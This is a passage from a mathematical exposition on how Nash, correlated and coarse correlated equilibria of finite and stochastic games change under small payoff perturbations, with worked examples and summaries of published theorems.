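The three cells on the diagonal are pure equilibria. In the first two, each player would do equally well by switching to action 3. These ties come from four payoffs, the row player's 1 and 2 in the bottom row and the column player's 1 and 2 in the last column. If all four rise by any amount, action 3 becomes strictly better than the others whatever the opponent does, and only the equilibrium with payoffs (3, 3) remains. If all four fall by a small amount $\alpha$, all three pure equilibria are strict and survive any further changes below $\alpha/2$. Lowering the four payoffs also creates a mixed equilibrium close to each of the first two pure ones.

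A game can lose one pure equilibrium and still have another. Pauly observes that the games in which a given profile is a pure equilibrium form a closed set, meaning that the limit of a sequence of such games is also in the set. This follows from the weak inequalities that define equilibrium. Since there are only finitely many profiles, and a finite union of closed sets is closed, the games with at least one pure equilibrium also form a closed set. This set is not open, because arbitrarily small changes to some games in it remove every pure equilibrium. For example, the game with the thief has a pure equilibrium at $d = 0$ but none for any positive $d$.

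So if a game has no pure equilibrium, neither does any sufficiently close game. In matching pennies with stakes of 1, the loser at every profile would gain 2 by switching, so no game at distance less than 1 from it has a pure equilibrium. The existence of a pure equilibrium can also survive all small changes when no particular pure equilibrium does. In the one-player game at $d = 0$, a small change can eliminate either action as an equilibrium, but every nearby game still has a pure equilibrium.

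Zhang (2024), in *Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games*, considers how a mediator could use small payments to create better pure equilibria.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 102 | 0, 102 |
| 1 | 102, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 102, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

The pure equilibria are (1, 1) and (2, 2). The better one gives the players an average of 2 each, compared with 100 each at (0, 0). A mediator who promises payments totalling less than 1 at any outcome cannot create a new pure equilibrium. With 1 to spend, the mediator can promise it to the row player at (0, 1), who would otherwise get 0 there. This makes (0, 1) an equilibrium, with an average payoff of 51 before the payment. With 4 to spend, the mediator can promise each player 2 at (0, 0), making it an equilibrium.

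As the budget grows, the efficiency of the best equilibrium jumps from 2% to 51% to 100%. Zhang proves that efficiency is continuous from the right as a function of the budget, so each new level is reached at the threshold itself. But at the threshold, the new equilibrium depends on a tie. If a mediator promised exactly 1 and had overestimated the row player's payoff at (0, 1) by a cent, the payment would not create the intended equilibrium.

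### How many pure equilibria depend on ties

Games with random payoffs give a sense of how much ties can matter. Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues (2019), in *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games*, study games with $N$ players who have two actions each. They draw all the payoffs independently from the same distribution, and write $\alpha$ for the probability that two of these payoffs are equal. At a given profile, each player's other action is no better with probability $(1+\alpha)/2$ and strictly worse with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$. There are $2^N$ profiles, so the expected numbers of equilibria are

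$$(1+\alpha)^N \text{ pure equilibria, of which } (1-\alpha)^N \text{ are strict.}$$

If every payoff is 1 or −1 with equal probability, then $\alpha = 1/2$. A game with 15 players then has, on average, about 438 pure equilibria but only about 0.00003 strict ones.

Suppose we add to each payoff a tiny random amount, drawn independently from a continuous distribution. Two payoffs are then equal with probability zero, so any pure equilibrium is strict, and the expected number of pure equilibria falls from 438 to 1. As the number of players grows, the probability that such a game has no pure equilibrium tends to $1/e$, or about 37%.

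Rounding has the opposite effect, because it creates ties. Pradelski and Tarbush draw payoffs uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to $\rho$ and let the number of players grow. If $\rho$ grows faster than the number of players, the probability that a pure equilibrium exists tends to $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, as it does without ties. If $\rho$ grows more slowly, the probability tends to 1. In a game with many players, the recorded payoffs may therefore have a pure equilibrium only because of rounding.

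Another way to prove that a game has a pure equilibrium is to show that it belongs to a class of games that always have one. Luckraz (2026) discusses several such classes in *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games* and notes that few known conditions are both necessary and sufficient. In an exact potential game, whenever one player alone switches actions, a single function $P$ of the action profile changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. A profile that maximizes $P$ is a pure equilibrium, because any profitable switch would raise $P$.

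Luckraz proves that a game has an exact potential, a function $P$ that changes by a player's gain whenever that player alone switches actions, exactly when the total gain of any two players who each switch once is the same whichever of them switches first. This condition is an equation between payoffs, so most errors in the payoffs break it, however small. If $P$ is highest at only one profile, that profile is a strict equilibrium and still survives small changes. But if $P$ is highest at several profiles, all the pure equilibria can vanish. For example, if two players have two actions each and every payoff is zero, $P$ is constant and every profile is an equilibrium. If the payoffs change to those of matching pennies played for a millionth of a cent, no pure equilibrium is left.

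### Matching pennies with two stakes

The mixed equilibrium of that tiny matching pennies game depends on the relative size of the stakes. In Pauly's version, the column player pays the row player $a$ if both choose their first action and $b$ if both choose their second. If their choices differ, neither pays.

| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| First | $a$, $-a$ | 0, 0 |
| Second | 0, 0 | $b$, $-b$ |

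Suppose both stakes are positive, and let $q$ be the probability that the column player chooses the first action. The row player expects $aq$ from the first action and $b(1-q)$ from the second. Neither player can use a single action in equilibrium, so these must be equal, which gives

$$q = \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

The same calculation for the column player's payoffs shows that the row player also chooses the first action with probability $b/(a+b)$. These strategies form the only equilibrium.

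If both stakes shrink to zero while staying equal, the probability remains 1/2. If $a$ is always three times $b$, it remains 1/4. If $a$ shrinks much faster than $b$, for instance with $a = b^2$, the probability tends to 1. Every number from 0 to 1 is a limit along some path. When both stakes are exactly zero, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, so all these limits are equilibria. But a single equilibrium can't match all of them, so no selection is continuous at that point, even among games with nonnegative stakes.

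When the stakes are positive, the equilibrium varies continuously, but it becomes more sensitive to payoff changes as the stakes shrink. If both stakes equal $s$, a small increase in $a$ lowers the probability of the first action by about $1/(4s)$ times the increase. An increase of 0.001 lowers it by about 0.00025 when both stakes are 1, but by about 0.024 when both are 0.01. If the stakes are 0.001 and 0.003, swapping them changes each payoff by at most 0.002 but moves the probability from 3/4 to 1/4.

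The equilibrium can also jump when only one stake reaches zero. Suppose $b$ is 1. As $a$ falls towards zero, each player's probability of choosing their first action approaches 1. At $a = 0$ the column player chooses the first action for certain, since that means paying nothing, and the row player may do anything. Once $a$ is negative, the row player's second action is better whatever the column player does, so the row player's probability of choosing the first action drops to 0. The row player's expected payoff changes continuously, shrinking to 0 as $ab/(a+b)$ while $a$ is positive and staying at 0 once $a$ is zero or negative.

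### A jump that must happen somewhere

So far, each jump has come at a game with a tie. But a family of games can have no continuous selection across the whole family even when every game in it has a strict equilibrium, which survives small payoff changes. Suppose two players each choose A or B. Each gets 1 if their choices match, and anyone who plays B also gets a bonus $t$, which may be negative.

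| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, $t$ |
| B | $t$, 0 | $1+t$, $1+t$ |

If $t$ is below −1, the penalty for playing B outweighs the reward for matching, so (A, A) is the only equilibrium. If $t$ is above 1, the bonus for playing B outweighs that reward, so (B, B) is the only equilibrium. Between −1 and 1, both are strict equilibria, and there is also a mixed one. If the other player chooses B with probability $q$, the expected payoff is $1 - q$ from A and $q + t$ from B, so a player is indifferent when $q = (1-t)/2$.

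Any rule that selects one equilibrium for each $t$ from −2 to 2 must jump somewhere. It has to select (A, A) at −2 and (B, B) at 2. The three equilibria never meet between −1 and 1, so a rule that is continuous there must follow one of them the whole way. It jumps at $t = 1$ if it follows (A, A) and at $t = -1$ if it follows (B, B). If it follows the mixed equilibrium, it jumps at both points, because that equilibrium's probability of B falls from 1 to 0 as $t$ rises from −1 to 1. A rule can avoid both of these jumps by switching from (A, A) to (B, B) at some $t$ in between, but then it jumps there.

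Two payoffs are tied only at the ends of the interval, and even there one of the pure equilibria is strict. At $t = 1$, for example, (A, A) is about to vanish, but (B, B) is strict because it gives each player 2, while a deviation gives only 0. For every $t$, we can therefore choose an equilibrium that survives small changes in either direction, but we cannot join these choices into a single continuous rule.

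The size of the jump in payoffs depends on where the rule switches. A rule that always selects the pure equilibrium with the higher payoff switches at $t = 0$, where both equilibria have a payoff of 1, so the players' actions jump but their payoffs don't. If the players instead stay at (A, A) for as long as it is an equilibrium, they switch when $t$ passes 1, and their payoffs jump from 1 to 2.

At $t = 1$ the mixed equilibrium merges with (A, A), and beyond that point neither exists. In the three-by-three game, the near-copies of the tied equilibria vanish in the same way when the reduction $\alpha$ shrinks to zero. *Multi-agent Economics and the Emergence of Critical Markets* (2018) relates these abrupt changes in the number of Nash equilibria to catastrophe theory, which studies how solutions appear and vanish as parameters vary smoothly.

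After a merger of this kind, restoring the parameter's old value may not restore the old behaviour. This effect is called hysteresis. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 and the players are at (A, A), getting 1 each. If the bonus rises above 1, the players move to (B, B). If it then returns to 0.5, (B, B) is still an equilibrium, so they have no reason to leave, and they now get 1.5 each. To predict their behaviour at 0.5, we need to know the bonus's history as well as its current value.

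Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010), in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, found a similar effect in a model where players are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. Gradually imposing taxes and then removing them can move the players from a poor equilibrium to one that is better for both. Small disturbances can also push players past the point where their equilibrium disappears, and restoring the original conditions does not always bring them back. Wolpert and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be worth accepting a lower total payoff to stay away from such points.

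*Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (2020) applies the same idea to a population that has settled on a wasteful technology. In one simulation, a control parameter rises until the prevailing equilibrium merges with an unstable mixed one. The share of resources invested in the wasteful technology then drops from 69% to 15% in a single step. When the parameter returns to zero, the population adopts the better technology instead of returning to the wasteful one.

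### Close games with unrelated equilibrium payoffs

Multiplying all payoffs by one millionth brings any two games with the same players and actions close together without changing the equilibria of either. But the equilibrium payoffs are then near zero too, so the players have little reason to care which of the two games they are in.

Lehrer and colleagues prove that two games can be arbitrarily close while their equilibrium payoffs differ greatly. For any two games $G$ and $G'$ with the same number of players, and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there are two $\varepsilon$-close games, one with exactly the Nash and correlated equilibrium payoffs of $G$ and the other with exactly those of $G'$.

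Their construction for two players places both games inside a larger one. They first make $G$ and $G'$ the same size by duplicating actions, which doesn't affect the equilibrium payoffs. They can also assume that all payoffs are positive, since adding a constant to every payoff shifts the equilibrium payoffs by that constant and changes nothing else. They then combine the two games into a table with four blocks:

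$$\Gamma_e = \begin{pmatrix} G' & (G_1 - e,\; 0) \\ (G'_1 + e,\; 0) & G \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each player now has two sets of actions, one from each game. If both players use their actions from $G'$, they get the payoffs of $G'$, and if both use their actions from $G$, they get the payoffs of $G$. In the other two blocks the column player gets 0. The row player's payoffs there are those of the game from which the column player has taken an action, with $e$ added in the lower left block and subtracted in the upper right. ($G_1$ and $G'_1$ stand for the row player's payoffs in the two games.)

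If $e$ is positive, each row in the lower half gives the row player $e$ more than the corresponding row in the upper half, against every column. The row player therefore never uses the upper half. The column player then gets 0 from any column on the left and a positive payoff from any column on the right, so never uses the left half, and only $G$ remains. If $e$ is negative, each upper row is better than the corresponding lower row, the column player responds by staying on the left, and only $G'$ remains.

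In both cases the argument also applies to correlated equilibria, because a player told to use an action that is always worse than another would disobey. Payoffs in $\Gamma_e$ and $\Gamma_{-e}$ differ by at most $2|e|$, so the two games can be as close as we like.

If each player has one action in each of the games $G$ and $G'$, and gets 1 in $G$ and 100 in $G'$, then each player has two actions in the combined game.

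| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 100, 100 | $1-e$, 0 |
| Bottom | $100+e$, 0 | 1, 1 |

At $e = -0.01$, Top gives the row player 0.01 more than Bottom whatever the column player does. The row player therefore chooses Top, the column player chooses Left, and both get 100. At $e = 0.01$, Bottom gives the row player 0.01 more, so the row player chooses Bottom, the column player chooses Right, and both get 1. Rounded to the nearest tenth, the payoffs in the table are the same in both cases.

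The row player would be far better off if everyone knew that Top was the only option. But when $e$ is positive, Bottom is always slightly better than Top, so the column player expects Bottom and chooses Right. The 0.01 gain from choosing Bottom therefore leaves each player 99 worse off.

At $e = 0$ the row player is indifferent between Top and Bottom whatever the column player does. The column player prefers Left if the row player chooses Top with probability above 1/101, prefers Right if the probability is below 1/101, and is indifferent if it is exactly 1/101. The Nash equilibria therefore form a connected path from (Top, Left) to (Bottom, Right), along which the row player's payoff takes every value from 100 down to 1. Only one end of this path remains an equilibrium when $e$ is positive, and only the other end does when $e$ is negative.

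Upper hemicontinuity still implies that if a sequence of games with the same equilibrium payoffs converges, the limit game must have those payoffs too, though it may have others. Lehrer and colleagues prove that this is the only restriction. Whenever the Nash and correlated equilibrium payoffs of $G'$ include those of $G$, some sequence of games with exactly the equilibrium payoffs of $G$ converges to a game with exactly those of $G'$.

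Changing the top right cell of the last table to (0, 100) gives an example with two actions. At $e = 0$, the Nash equilibria are (Top, Left), where both players get 100, and (Bottom, Right), where both get 1. For every positive $e$, only (Bottom, Right) remains.

The theorem shows that such pairs of close games exist, not that every game belongs to one. Chicken's two pure equilibria, for instance, survive any payoff changes smaller than 1/2. Games on a border like $e = 0$ are rare because they require exact ties, but a game can lie near the border without any ties. At $e = 0.01$, (Bottom, Right) is a strict equilibrium, but it is guaranteed to survive only payoff changes smaller than 0.005.

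## Correlated equilibria under small payoff changes

The correlated equilibria of a finite game form a polytope defined by linear inequalities, whose coefficients are differences between payoffs. In the game with the thief and the guard, this polytope jumps after a small payoff change, just as the Nash equilibria do, even though the inequalities change only slightly.

Suppose a mediator privately tells the thief which target to rob and the guard which one to watch. Write $p_{TL}$ for the probability of recommending (T, L), and so on. In the list below, the first two inequalities ensure that the thief obeys T and B, and the last two that the guard obeys L and R:

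$$p_{TR} \ge d\,p_{TL}, \quad d\,p_{BL} \ge p_{BR}, \quad p_{TL} \ge p_{BL}, \quad p_{BR} \ge p_{TR}.$$

When $d > 0$, they link up into a chain:

$$p_{TR} \ge d\,p_{TL} \ge d\,p_{BL} \ge p_{BR} \ge p_{TR}.$$

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so every step is an equality, and the only correlated equilibrium is the mixed Nash equilibrium. When $d = 0$, the second inequality gives $p_{BR} = 0$, and the fourth then gives $p_{TR} = 0$. The guard always watches the vault, and the thief robs it with any probability from 1/2 to 1. When $d < 0$, the second inequality forces both $p_{BL}$ and $p_{BR}$ to be 0, so only (T, L) remains. The correlated equilibria are therefore the same as the Nash equilibria at every $d$, and the guard's payoff still drops from 1 to 1/2 as $d$ passes zero.

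### How tilting an inequality can shrink a polytope

The probability distributions over four cells form a tetrahedron, with one corner for each cell. At $d = 0$, the inequality $d\,p_{BL} \ge p_{BR}$ holds only on the face where $p_{BR} = 0$, because its bounding plane contains that face. If $d$ is negative, the plane tilts and meets the tetrahedron only along the edge between (T, L) and (T, R). If $d$ is positive, the plane tilts the other way, and the inequality holds on a thin wedge next to the face. But the inequality $p_{TR} \ge d\,p_{TL}$, which holds everywhere at $d = 0$, then excludes every correlated equilibrium of the game at $d = 0$, since they all have $p_{TR} = 0$ and $p_{TL} \ge 1/2$.

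This can't happen if some correlated equilibrium $p^\circ$ satisfies every obedience inequality strictly. Moving slightly from any other correlated equilibrium towards $p^\circ$ makes all the inequalities strict, so the resulting distribution is still a correlated equilibrium after a small enough payoff change. Therefore no correlated equilibrium vanishes, and the correspondence is continuous at the original game.

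In chicken, Aumann's distribution can serve as $p^\circ$. It satisfies each inequality with 1/3 to spare, and changing each payoff by at most $d$ reduces this slack by at most $2d$. So moving any correlated equilibrium of chicken a fraction $6d$ of the way towards Aumann's distribution gives a correlated equilibrium of the new game. For $d = 0.001$, no probability has to change by more than 0.006.

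A suitable $p^\circ$ exists whenever the polytope has full dimension and no player has two actions with identical payoffs. The second condition matters because if every payoff is zero, the polytope contains all distributions, but a tiny payoff change can reduce it to a point.

Draisma and colleagues find that in a two-by-two game, the polytope is either three-dimensional or a single point unless a player's two actions tie against some action of the other player. The polytope can change from one type to the other only at such a tie. In the coordination game with bonus $t$, for example, the polytope is three-dimensional when $t$ is between −1 and 1. The obedience inequalities limit $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BA}$ to at most $(1-t)/(1+t)$ times $p_{AA}$, so the polytope gets thinner as $t$ approaches 1, and at $t = 1$ it is the line segment from (A, A) to (B, B). For $t > 1$, only (B, B) remains. A coin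 flip between (A, A) and (B, B) is therefore a correlated equilibrium at $t = 1$, but at $t = 1.001$ there is no correlated equilibrium near it.

Correlated equilibria can also jump when the Nash equilibrium doesn't move. *Is having a unique equilibrium robust?* (Viossat, 2008) gives an example that extends a three-by-three game by Moulin and Vial.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | −1, $x$ |
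| 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | −1, $x$ |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, $x$ |
| 4 | $x$, −1 | $x$, −1 | $x$, −1 | 0, 0 |

For every $x$ above 1, the only Nash equilibrium is (4, 4), where both players get 0. Both can do better if a mediator chooses at random among the six cells where one player gets 1 and the other gets 2. A player told to play 1, 2 or 3 expects 1.5 from obeying and $x$ from switching to 4, so this is a correlated equilibrium as long as $x \le 1.5$.

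When $x > 1.5$, the mediator can't use those cells. Let $P$ be the probability that the mediator tells neither player to play 4. In that case the two players together get at most 3, but each could get $x$ by switching to 4. They would both obey only if $3P \ge 2xP$, which requires $P = 0$. A player whose opponent always plays 4 also prefers 4, so (4, 4) is the only correlated equilibrium. If $x$ rises from 1.5 to 1.501, the highest total payoff in a correlated equilibrium falls from 3 to 0, while the Nash equilibrium does not change.

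### Blending equilibria with a lottery

The set of correlated equilibria is convex, so a mediator can draw lots between two of them and the result is again a correlated equilibrium. This allows a continuous rule to select a correlated equilibrium of the coordination game for every $t$ from −2 to 2, which no continuous rule can do for Nash equilibria. The rule selects (A, A) when $t$ is below −1 and (B, B) when $t$ is above 1. For $t$ from −1 to 1, a lottery picks (B, B) with probability $(1+t)/2$ and (A, A) otherwise.

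A lottery can't rescue exact equilibrium for the thief and the guard, because there is only one correlated equilibrium on each side of $d = 0$. But approximate correlated equilibria always have a continuous selection. Fix a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a bounded region of payoff space. Choose finitely many grid games $G_1, G_2, \dots$ so that every game in the region is closer than $\varepsilon/2$ to at least one of them, and pick any correlated equilibrium $p_j$ of each $G_j$. Then define

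$$f(G) = \sum_j w_j(G)\,p_j, \qquad w_j(G) = \frac{\max(0,\ \varepsilon/2 - \lVert G - G_j \rVert)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \varepsilon/2 - \lVert G - G_k \rVert)}.$$

Only grid games within $\varepsilon/2$ of $G$ have positive weight. By the $2d$ bound, the equilibrium of each such game is an $\varepsilon$-approximate correlated equilibrium of $G$, meaning that a player who has heard a recommendation gains at most $\varepsilon$ by disobeying. The inequalities that express this are linear in the distribution, so the weighted average satisfies them too. The weights vary continuously with the payoffs, so $f(G)$ does too.

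In the thief and guard example, with grid games at $d = -0.01$ and $d = 0.01$, the weight shifts steadily from (T, L) to the mixed equilibrium as $d$ increases from one to the other. At $d = 0$, a fair coin decides between the two, so the thief robs the vault 75% of the time. A thief told to rob the shed could gain about 0.01 by robbing the vault instead.

The thief's behaviour now changes continuously, but still fast. For small $\varepsilon$, in every $\varepsilon$-approximate correlated equilibrium, the thief never robs the shed at $d = -10\varepsilon$ and robs it at least 40% of the time at $d = 10\varepsilon$. Any continuous rule must make this change within an interval of length $20\varepsilon$, so the change gets steeper as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

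Blending doesn't work for approximate Nash equilibria, because players who randomise independently can't follow a common lottery. At $t = 0$, both (A, A) and (B, B) are equilibria of the coordination game. If we average the players' strategies with weight 3/4 on (A, A), each player independently chooses A with probability 3/4. Each player's expected payoff is then 0.625, but either could get 0.75 by always choosing A.

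No other method can produce a continuous selection here either if $\varepsilon < 1/8$. Suppose $t \ge 0$, and let $p$ be the smaller of the two players' probabilities of choosing B. If $p = 3/4$, the player with that probability gets at least 1/2 more from B than from A but plays A a quarter of the time, and so could gain at least 1/8 by always playing B. Therefore $p$ can't pass through 3/4 as $t$ goes from 0 to 2. At $t = 2$, B is so much better than A that both probabilities exceed 7/8, so both must already exceed 3/4 at $t = 0$. The same argument with A and B exchanged, as $t$ goes from 0 to $-2$, shows that both players must also choose A with probability above 3/4 at $t = 0$, which is impossible.

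### Errors about how patient the players are

*Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) uses the same blending argument for stochastic games, in which players act repeatedly and their actions affect the situation they face next. The payoff at each stage is known, but the weight that each player gives to each stage is not. These weights add up to 1 and never increase over time. Neyman measures errors in the weights by the largest error in any single weight.

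Exact solutions can also jump here when the stage weights change slightly. Suppose one player must choose between a payoff of 1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and 1 at every later stage. If the first stage has weight $w_1$, these options are worth $w_1$ and $1 - w_1$, so the only optimal choice switches from the second option to the first as $w_1$ rises past $1/2$.

Neyman studies finite stochastic games in which a mediator can keep sending private signals during play. He proves that for every such game and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a continuous rule that assigns an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium to each combination of weights. The rule is uniformly continuous, so one bound on the size of the error works for all weights. As with the grid of games, the proof covers the possible weights with finitely many regions and blends one solution from each.

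Covering all the ways of valuing payoffs with finitely many regions is difficult because players can be arbitrarily patient. As a player averages over more stages, the weight on each stage shrinks to zero, and the limit is no longer a way of valuing payoffs. Neyman adds these limits to the space and covers their neighbourhoods with strategies that work for all sufficiently patient players at once. Such strategies always exist in finite stochastic games if a mediator sends signals throughout the game. Neyman lists as an open problem whether they always exist without a mediator when there are three or more players.

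Neyman obtains a weaker result for Nash equilibrium when such strategies exist without a mediator, as they do in all finite two-player games. Finitely many regions cover all possible weights, and in each region a single strategy profile is an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium throughout. The theorem provides no continuous rule for moving between regions, and Neyman explains that an average of approximate Nash equilibria need not be one itself.

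The coordination game can be turned into a stochastic game with no continuous selection of $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibria for $\varepsilon < 1/8$. Two players each choose A or B once. At every stage, each player gets 1 if the choices matched. A player who chose B also gains 2 at the first stage and loses 2 at every later stage. If both players give the first stage weight $w_1$, this is the coordination game with bonus $t = 4w_1 - 2$. As $w_1$ rises from near 0 to 1, $t$ rises from near −2 to 2, which rules out a continuous selection.

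### When a unique equilibrium stays unique

If a game has only one Nash equilibrium, upper hemicontinuity ensures that all Nash equilibria of nearby games are close to it, but a nearby game could have several. Viossat reports that *Regularity and Stability of Equilibrium Points of Bimatrix Games* (Jansen, 1981) showed that if a two-player game has a unique Nash equilibrium, so does every sufficiently close game.

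Every two-player game has a quasi-strict equilibrium, so if a two-player game has only one equilibrium, it must be quasi-strict. In every equilibrium of a nearby game, the actions used in the original equilibrium keep positive probability and the unused actions remain strictly worse, so the equilibria of the nearby game use the same actions and are also quasi-strict.

Suppose a nearby game had two such equilibria. Each action's expected payoff is linear in the other player's strategy, so the actions in use remain equally good all along the straight line through the two equilibria. If we follow this line past one of them, we keep finding equilibria until the probability of an action in use reaches zero or an unused action becomes as good as those in use. That point is still an equilibrium, but it either uses fewer actions or is not quasi-strict, which is a contradiction.

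This argument does not work with three players, because an action's expected payoff then depends on products of the other two players' probabilities. The result does not hold either, as Viossat shows with a game supplied by Eilon Solan. In this game, the first player chooses Top or Bottom, the second Left or Right, and the third West or East.

| West | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
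| Bottom | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |

| East | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0, $1-e$ | 1, 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

We call Top, Left and West the players' first actions. At $e = 0$, the second player gets 1 for not matching the first, the third for not matching the second, and the first for not matching the third, except that everyone gets 1 if all three choose their first actions.

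That exception, (Top, Left, West), is the only Nash equilibrium at $e = 0$. In any other equilibrium where one player doesn't randomise, the next player must mismatch that player, and so on around the circle. With three players, the first would have to mismatch their own action. If all three randomise, let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the probabilities that they choose their second actions. The first player is indifferent only if $z = y(1-z)$, which implies $y > z$. By symmetry $z > x$ and $x > y$, which is impossible.

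When $e$ is positive, the game has infinitely many equilibria. The second and third players play Left and West, and the first player, who gets 1 either way, can play Bottom with any probability up to $e/(1+e)$. The third player prefers West because the small loss of $e$ from East at (Top, Left) outweighs the unlikely benefit of mismatching at (Bottom, Left). These equilibria are all close to the original one, so the prediction hardly changes, but it is no longer unique.

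At $e = 0$, each player would do equally well by deviating from (Top, Left, West), so that equilibrium is not quasi-strict. The game also has other correlated equilibria. In one, a mediator recommends, with equal probability, one of the six profiles in which at least one player plays their first action and at least one plays their second. Following either recommendation gives a player an expected payoff of 2/3. Switching gives 1/3 to a player told to play their first action and 2/3 to a player told to play their second, so nobody gains by disobeying.

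The same difficulty can arise in two-player games if we consider only symmetric equilibria. Viossat gives a symmetric three-by-three game with exactly one symmetric Nash equilibrium at $e = 0$ and three for every small positive $e$. This is consistent with Jansen's theorem because the game at $e = 0$ also has asymmetric equilibria. If the unique symmetric equilibrium is quasi-strict, the game still has only one symmetric equilibrium after small payoff changes that keep it symmetric. For games with continuous strategy spaces, *On the Openness of Unique Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibrium* (Klis, 2019) gives smoothness and concavity conditions under which a unique equilibrium stays unique.

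### A unique correlated equilibrium

Viossat's main theorem is that if a finite game with any number of players has a unique correlated equilibrium, then so does every game with sufficiently close payoffs. The two equilibria put positive probability on the same action profiles.

Let $\sigma$ be the unique correlated equilibrium. It must be a Nash equilibrium, since every game has a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium is a correlated one. The hardest step is to prove that $\sigma$ is quasi-strict. Viossat uses switching rules. A switching rule for a player specifies what to play in place of each of that player's actions, possibly at random. Nau and McCardle showed in 1990 that every game has a set of switching rules, one for each player, such that the amounts each player would gain by applying their rule alone add up to at least zero at every action profile. The total is strictly positive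 at any profile that has probability zero in all correlated equilibria.

These rules leave the strategies in $\sigma$ unchanged. If each player is restricted to mixed strategies that their rule doesn't alter, the restricted game has a Nash equilibrium. A theorem of Myerson's implies that this is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so it must be $\sigma$.

Suppose one player chooses an action $b$ that $\sigma$ never uses, while everyone else follows $\sigma$. No correlated equilibrium gives positive probability to a profile containing $b$, so the total gain from applying the rules is strictly positive. The other players gain nothing, because their rules don't change their strategies. The whole gain therefore goes to the player who chose $b$, so $b$ is not a best response and $\sigma$ is quasi-strict.

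By the same reasoning as for two players, any Nash equilibrium $\sigma'$ of a sufficiently close game uses the same actions as $\sigma$ and is quasi-strict. So $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ satisfy the same obedience and nonnegativity inequalities with equality. An obedience inequality is strict only when it compares a used action with an unused one.

If the close game had another correlated equilibrium, its polytope of correlated equilibria would have a corner $z$ different from $\sigma'$. The inequalities that hold with equality at $z$ determine it completely, so at least one of them is strict at $\sigma'$. That inequality is then strict at $\sigma$ too. By upper hemicontinuity, every correlated equilibrium of the close game is near $\sigma$, so the inequality is also strict at $z$, which is a contradiction. Therefore $\sigma'$ is the only correlated equilibrium of the close game.

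The theorem doesn't specify how close the games must be. The thief and guard game has a unique correlated equilibrium at $d = 0.01$, but lowering one payoff by 0.01 gives a game with infinitely many.

It also rarely applies when three or more players randomise. *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) shows this with a counting argument. If $n$ players have two actions each, there are $2n$ obedience inequalities, and a corner of the polytope can put positive probability on at most $2n + 1$ profiles. If all the players randomise in a Nash equilibrium, all $2^n$ profiles have positive probability. With three players that is eight profiles, one more than a corner can have. A unique correlated equilibrium is always a corner, so this Nash equilibrium can't be the only correlated one. The paper extends the result to larger action sets, except in a negligible set of games.

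### Games with exactly k equilibria

For any $k \ge 2$, some games with exactly $k$ Nash equilibria have a different number after arbitrarily small payoff changes. Viossat's example for $k = 3$ is a game with a small parameter $e$.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| M | −1, −1 | $e$, $e$ | −1, 0 |
| B | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

At $e = 0$, each player can guarantee 0 by choosing the third action, and no cell gives either player more than 0. In equilibrium both players must therefore get 0 for certain, which happens only in the diagonal cells. These three cells are the only Nash equilibria and are also the corners of the correlated polytope.

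If $e$ is negative, (M, M) stops being an equilibrium and two Nash equilibria remain. If $e$ is positive, (M, M) remains an equilibrium, and a new one appears near it in which each player chooses M with probability $1/(1+e)$ and the third action otherwise. The game then has four Nash equilibria, and its correlated equilibrium polytope has six corners.

In a two-player game, a unique equilibrium is always quasi-strict, but when there are several, some may not be. At $e = 0$, for instance, each player could switch from M to the third action without losing anything. Jansen proved that if every equilibrium of a two-player game is quasi-strict, the game has finitely many equilibria and every sufficiently close game has the same number. Viossat extends this to more players by requiring every equilibrium to be strongly stable. *Strongly Stable Equilibrium Points of N-Person Noncooperative Games*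 defines an equilibrium as strongly stable if it moves continuously under small payoff changes and doesn't split into several.

### Games with one coarse correlated outcome

In a correlated equilibrium, players hear their recommendations before deciding whether to obey. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, they must decide beforehand either to obey any recommendation or to commit to one fixed action. A distribution $p$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium if

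$$\sum_a p(a)\,\bigl[u_i(a) - u_i(b_i, a_{-i})\bigr] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every action } b_i.$$

Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so having a unique coarse correlated equilibrium is a stronger condition than having a unique correlated equilibrium. In rock–paper–scissors, the only correlated equilibrium is for both players to randomise evenly and independently. But the game has another coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws one action uniformly at random and both players play it. They always tie, for a payoff of 0, and a player who switched to any fixed action would still expect 0.

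Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, characterise the games with only one. A pure profile $a^*$ is the unique coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when there are positive weights $\gamma_i$ such that

$$\Phi(a) = \sum_i \gamma_i \bigl[u_i(a) - u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i})\bigr] < 0 \quad \text{for every profile } a \ne a^*.$$

If this condition holds, any distribution that puts positive probability on profiles other than $a^*$ gives $\Phi$ a negative expected value. At least one player then gains by committing to $a_i^*$, so the distribution is not an equilibrium. Taking $a$ to be a profile in which only one player deviates from $a^*$ shows that $a^*$ is strict. The proof of the converse uses the minimax theorem to find the weights.

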